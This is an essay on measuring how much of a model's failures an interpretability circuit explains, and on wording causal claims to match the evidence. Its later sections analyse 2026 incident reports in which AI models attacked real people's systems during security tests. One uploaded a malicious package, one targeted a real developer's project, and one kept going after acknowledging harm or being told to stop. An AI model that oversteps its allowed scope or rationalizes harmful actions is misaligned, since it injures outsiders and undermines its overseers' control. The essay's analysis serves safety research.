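These cut-offs are used to select circuits, and reaching one doesn't show that a circuit is the cause of anything. Zhang and colleagues state their cut-off in a note to their results without arguing for it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their procedure as the standard protocol. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such cut-offs "may lack theoretical grounding" and will need calibration against evidence.

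Researchers could calibrate a threshold on models with a known mechanism by comparing the true circuit's score with the scores of slightly wrong circuits. The threshold would probably apply to only one kind of ablation, since Geng and colleagues found a small model in which zero ablation usually ranked an edited circuit above the true one.

Passing a cut-off can guarantee little about a circuit. Zhang and colleagues selected circuits by applying the 0.85 rule to a validation set under resample ablation. On the test prompts, the EAP-IG circuit for the docstring task scored 0.842 under resampling and 0.651 under mean ablation, both below the cut-off. But under mean ablation it reproduced more of the model's errors than any other docstring circuit. On the IOI task, the Edge Pruning circuits scored 1.002 under resampling and 1.486 under mean ablation. The score of 1.486 passes because the rule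 has no upper limit.

The 11-neuron circuit for "eat", the leading example in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, reached the 0.95 cut-off with a completeness of 0.2. Without those neurons, the model still gives the word a probability of almost 20%, so other parts of the model also support the prediction.

### Four ways to set the bar

If investigators fix a threshold before they see the results, they can't decide afterwards that whatever score they got is good enough, and readers can compare investigations. A threshold is most meaningful where contributions add up, because the score is then a true share. A defensible threshold would have both an upper and a lower limit, apply to the failures alone, and specify the ablation. Even then, two nearly identical circuits that scored 0.84 and 0.86 would get opposite verdicts if the lower limit were 0.85.

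Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting correct agreement and error agreement separately against circuit size, from the empty circuit to the full model, instead of choosing a single size. A gap between the curves at every size is stronger evidence of a missing mechanism than a gap at one tested size. But the curves don't determine how much agreement is enough to call a mechanism the cause, and an investigator who wants to describe or disable a mechanism still has to choose a size. Hand-built circuits often have no natural sequence of sizes, so they appear only as single points.

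Comparing a circuit's score with those of its rivals, instead of with a fixed threshold, fits the way people usually argue about causes, since evidence for one explanation comes partly from the failure of others. It also guards against high scores that almost anything would achieve. However, the best available explanation may still be bad. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduces far more of the IOI errors than the other three circuits in the comparison, but it still misses most of them. The result also depends on which rivals are included. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that a claim of uniqueness requires ruling out the alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms.

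The share of errors a circuit must account for can also depend on the decision at stake. Suppose a system makes 884 errors per 100,000 requests, and ablating a circuit removes 707 of them, or 80%. If each error costs $10 to fix and the repair costs $2,000 per 100,000 requests, the repair pays for itself once it removes 200 errors, or 23%. If an error can injure someone and the operator will accept at most 10 per 100,000 requests, the repair has to remove 874, or 98.9%, so 80% is far too little.

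Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's usefulness directly. Its debugging utility is the probability that people fix an error with the explanation minus the probability that they fix it without one. If engineers fix 60% of errors with the explanation and 45% without it, its debugging utility is 0.15. This tests whether an explanation helps, though a partly wrong explanation can also help.

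The stakes of a failure determine how strong the evidence must be before someone acts on it, but they should not affect how an investigator describes the cause, because they do not change what the cause was. An investigator can use the same words for the same evidence whatever the stakes, and let the people responsible for the system decide whether a mechanism "necessary for 80% of the failures" is enough to act on.

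### Wording that matches the evidence

Four phrases cover most of what the tests can support.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Involved in" | Ablating or swapping the mechanism changes the wrong answer more often than doing the same to random parts of the same size | Whether the failure depends on it |
| "Sufficient for *n* of *m* failures" | Run alone, the circuit gives the model's wrong answer on *n* of them and still matches its correct answers elsewhere | Whether another mechanism would also produce them |
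| "Necessary for *n* of *m* failures" | Ablating the circuit in the full model removes the wrong answer on *n* of them without general damage | Whether the circuit could produce them alone |
| "The main cause of" | The circuit is both necessary and sufficient for more than half of the failures in a new sample | What causes the rest |

Researchers use "sufficient" both for a mechanism that produces a behaviour at its ordinary strength and for one that can produce it when amplified. The Michael Batkin experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows that turning up the "known answer" features can make the model invent an answer, but not that these features do so at their ordinary strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes what patching identifies as a sufficient "control handle", but "can trigger" would be a clearer phrase for this kind of evidence.

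Requiring a circuit to account for more than half of the failures before calling it "the main cause" also sets a threshold, but this one follows from the meaning of "main". If the circuit produces a failure alone, no mechanism outside it is necessary for that failure, and if removing the circuit prevents the failure, no mechanism outside it is sufficient. When both hold for more than half of the failures, no separate mechanism can be the main cause of the same set. This assumes that the parts outside the circuit don't counteract one another and that the ablations don't create new effects.

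The circuit has to be both necessary and sufficient for the same failures. Suppose it is necessary for 70 of 100 failures and sufficient for 65. The two groups might share only 35 failures, too few to call the circuit the main cause. The number of failures tested also matters. If the circuit accounts for 20 of 25 failures, the whole 95% confidence interval lies above half, but if it accounts for 4 of 5, the interval extends down to 38%.

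By this scale, the enlarged IOI circuit of Zhang and colleagues is sufficient for 169 of 225 new failures under mean ablation. Calling it their main cause would also require showing that most of those failures disappear when the same heads are ablated in the full model. The evidence in *RESCUE* justifies calling its circuits necessary for most of these failures, but it doesn't justify calling them sufficient.

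When either of two mechanisms can produce the failure on its own, each is sufficient but not necessary, and neither is the main cause. When the failure needs both, each is necessary but not sufficient. Assigning each mechanism 50% of the cause would hide this difference, even though the first case requires repairing both mechanisms and the second requires repairing only one.

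## Reporting a partial explanation in an incident analysis

An incident report usually has to explain a failure before anyone fully understands it. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published analyses of incidents in which AI models attacked real people and companies during security tests. Each analysis explains only part of the failure.

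### The claim Anthropic withdrew

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required finding a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the models attacked systems belonging to outsiders. The incidents came from seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

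Anthropic reported three of the incidents in July, describing them as closer to operational failures. It said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this, and that Anthropic should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's statements alone.

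The model's written reasoning did describe its targets as simulated, and a claim limited to that would have been correct in July and would still be correct now. The word "because" added a causal claim that Anthropic hadn't yet tested.

Two of the later tests show why the model's statements were poor evidence. Both concern Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In the first, researchers took the tool output the model had received during the incident and showed it, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as real for only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise real output when shown it in isolation, but rarely did so during the run.

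In the second test, researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model about possible real-world harm. Its answers acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic calls this effect small, but an explanation that relies on the model's answers will depend on how investigators ask.

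### What the interpretability tools found

Anthropic also examined the models' activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph describing it. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps", in a large body of text. The table gives the main results. A rationalization signal is a description of the model as building a justification for carrying on. Anthropic counted a signal as stable if it appeared in at least three of five descriptions of the same answer.

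| What Anthropic counted | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of words such as "perhaps" where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Descriptions with a "this is real" signal, for actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 44 of 234 (19%) | None reported |
| Stable rationalization signals in answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | None reported |
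| The same signals in answers where an internal research model said it would not attack a real target, but continued | 10 of 210 (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

Anthropic regards the Mythos 5 results as inconclusive on their own, and says they "weakly" suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It cautions that the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and that the lens detects only single words. It also notes that the descriptions that suggest rationalization may only summarise the argument for continuing that the model was writing.

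The comparison in the last row is also weaker than it looks. In 225 of 300 answers, the internal model wrote that it would not proceed against a real target, but it continued anyway in 210 of those and stopped in only 15. If Anthropic searched only those 15, it would have had about a 50% chance of finding no signal even if the true rate were the same 5%.

None of these percentages is a faithfulness or completeness score, because both scores require ablation and Anthropic's tools only read the activations. So the 19% doesn't mean that hidden doubts explain 19% of the behaviour, and it doesn't show that they influenced any decision. Even the weakest causal wording, "involved in", would need an intervention.

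"Weakly" is still a fair description because Anthropic reported the counts and the innocent interpretation next to it, and readers could not have judged the word without them.

### What replays measure

Anthropic came closer to identifying a cause by replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted a run from a chosen point, edited what the model had just read or written, and counted how often it took the harmful action again.

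At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, researchers added evidence that its environment was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

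The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going contributed to the biased reasoning.

The October analyses used the same approach on a different incident. In July 2026, during a security test run by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real developer uninvolved in the test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers said in August that they weren't yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic and AISI each published a longer analysis on 23 October.

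In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. When researchers replayed one run from one decision point, the model began the attack in 83% of replays. The rate fell to 13% when its reasoning included a statement of the harm. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the other three models tested from that point attacked in 0–13% of replays.

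The attack rate fell from 83% to 13%, a reduction of 84%. If pointing out the harm never provokes an attack, the lack of that thought was necessary for about 84% of the attacks from this point. This is a useful result about a factor in the reasoning, but it doesn't show which heads, neurons or features turned the reasoning into an action, because many different circuits could produce the same two percentages. The 84% also comes from one decision point in one run, so it can't be read as the share of all such incidents that the factor explains.

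In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding facts that showed the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope. But it went on to attack in every replay they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%).

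The two results are compatible because AISI changed the evidence in front of the model, while Anthropic changed the conclusion in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's September replays of the internal research model show the same contrast. That model backed away from a real company's systems in 5.5% of replays, and in 100% when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. But these replays can't explain why the model failed to reach that conclusion itself, because the researchers wrote it for the model.

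Järviniemi and colleagues state the limits of their explanation. They suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test this because it would require detailed information about the training. They also left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports another limit, that written reasoning alone is not enough to establish what drove the model's actions.

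The two organisations also disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Either would lower the attack rate in a test, so a lower rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Replays in which the models show no sign of suspecting a test would be better evidence.

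### A partial cause in training

Anthropic also searched its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms of the reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and in 2.0% towards the end, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

The assessment does identify a likely contributor. Anthropic had built training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, researchers resumed training from a mid-training checkpoint with a broader set of such tasks. The new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated tests, on a scale from 1 (best) to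 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

These numbers could be converted into a share, as in a normalized faithfulness score. Mythos 5 is 3.1 points above the best possible score, and training on the extra tasks removed 1.3 of those points, or 42%. But the new version was trained on a broader set of tasks than the one Anthropic had left out, so the 42% estimates how much of the gap more training of this kind can repair, and the omission may have caused less than that. Anthropic wrote that leaving the tasks out "likely did contribute", which is about as strong a claim as the experiment supports.

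### What European rules ask for

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to including a root-cause analysis in their reports of serious incidents. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

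This requirement covers outputs and contributing factors, but not a mechanism inside the model or a measure of how much of the failure the listed factors explain. Replays like Anthropic's would fit it well, but so would a list of factors with no numbers.

The deadlines are also short compared with the time these analyses took. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Anthropic's September assessment came about six weeks after its July report, and AISI's October analysis came 80 days after its first account of the incident. An attempted attack that harms nobody may not count as a serious incident under the Act.

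### What a report should state

Investigators who propose a circuit should give readers enough information to see how much of the failure it covers. The table lists what a report should state, with the corresponding details from Zhang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small's errors on indirect object identification (IOI). They enlarged a published circuit until it reproduced most of the errors.

| Item | What to state | The IOI error study |
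|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | The prompts, and the rule that makes an answer an error | On generated sentences with two names, the model scores the repeated name higher |
| Number of failures | Failures and total prompts in a test set not used to find the circuit | 225 errors in 26,000 prompts |
| Ablation | What replaces the complement, and what keeps running | Averages replace the other heads' outputs; the MLP layers keep running |
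| Baseline | The score of the starting point | The original 26 heads reproduce 32 errors (14.2%) |
| Size curve | Agreement at several sizes, and the unit of size | Two points: the original circuit, and the same circuit with 63 added pairs of head and position |
| Correct agreement | Share of the model's right answers that the circuit matches | 98.9% |
| Error agreement | Share of the model's errors that the circuit matches | 169 of 225 (75.1%) |
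| Interval | The sampling error of the error agreement | 69–80% |
| Random control | The score of random parts of the same kind and number | 17–41%, median 29% |
| Residual | Failures the circuit does not reproduce, and those it reproduces by an unknown route | 56 of the first kind and 32 to 49 of the second |
| Wording | A causal phrase that the evidence supports | "Sufficient for 169 of 225 errors under mean ablation" |

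Some entries need a second number. The enlarged circuit reproduces 60.9% of the errors under resample ablation, so the 75.1% depends on the choice of ablation. Two points are acceptable for the size curve because a hand-built circuit has no natural sequence of sizes. When a method produces such a sequence, Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the sizes before the final evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues traced two overlapping routes that together account for between 120 and 137 of the 225 errors. The other 88 to 105 errors have no traced cause. They include 32 that the original circuit already reproduced, which should be counted separately from the rest because reproducing an error is different from tracing its cause.

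The choice of denominator greatly affects how complete the explanation seems. The route through the S-Inhibition Heads is sufficient for 120 errors, which is 88% of those that Zhang and colleagues traced but only 53% of all errors in the test set. Someone reading "88%" in an incident summary would probably think the errors were almost fully explained. The 95% interval for the 53% is 47% to 60%, so the data don't firmly establish that this route is sufficient for even half of such errors.

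High correct agreement can also mislead when failures are rare. The model answered 25,775 of the test prompts correctly, and the enlarged circuit gives the wrong name on about 276 of them. In total, the circuit gives the wrong name on about 445 prompts, and the model made the error on only 169 (38%) of those. Most of the failures an investigator predicted with this circuit would therefore be false alarms. The report should include the number of correct prompts so that readers can do this calculation.

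A summary for people who will not read the table could be three sentences long:

> With the model's other attention heads ablated, the circuit gives the same wrong answer as the full model on 169 of 225 errors (75%, 95% interval 69–80%), and the same right answer on 98.9% of the other prompts. One route through the circuit is enough to produce 120 of the 225 errors (53%). The circuit does not reproduce 56 of the errors, and their cause is unknown.

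### Whether full scoring is possible after an incident

One objection is that nobody could fill in such a table for a frontier model in the weeks after an incident. The GPT-2 small task is a choice between two names on one token, while the Mythos 5 run that ended in the package upload contained almost 1,900 actions. Outside investigators may also lack the access they need, as AISI did for questions about training. A strict requirement could also make reports worse. Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying on only about a quarter of prompts, so an investigator who had to produce a circuit would be tempted to explain whichever token gave a clear graph.

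Much of this is right, but most of the list doesn't require a circuit. An investigator can state the target behaviour, the number of failures, the baseline, the interval, the residual and the wording for any explanation, including one based on replays. Anthropic's September assessment already contains many of these items, such as the 45% rate before any edit and the 90% of replays that stopped after a reminder.

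Replays also produce more failures to study. If the model takes the harmful action in 45% of replays from one decision point, 100 replays yield about 45 failures, and about 380 replays are enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. Those failures all come from the same moment in one incident, so they support claims about that moment and not about similar incidents. Anthropic also cautions that comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate, because language models graded most of the outputs.

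A developer with access to the model's weights could replace "weakly suggests" with a measured effect, without searching the model's connections for a whole circuit. Suppose researchers suppress the activation pattern that the autoencoder describes as building a justification, then replay the decision point. If the attack rate falls from 45% to 30%, and suppressing random patterns of the same strength changes nothing, the pattern was necessary for about a third of the attacks, provided the suppression causes no new ones. With 380 replays in each condition, the 15-point fall would have a margin of error of about seven points.

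The need to disclose quickly is a reason to report in stages. Anthropic attributes its July mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly, though quick disclosure was reasonable. A first report can describe what the model did and what it wrote, and state that nobody has tested the cause yet. Later versions can add replays, and then tests on the model's internals if anyone runs them.

Present methods may not yield a faithfulness score for a failure that is spread over thousands of actions and has no single decision point to replay. In that case, the report should list the score as "not measured" in its row of the table. Leaving the row blank, or replacing it with a paragraph about suggestive activations, can lead readers to assume that someone has found the mechanism.
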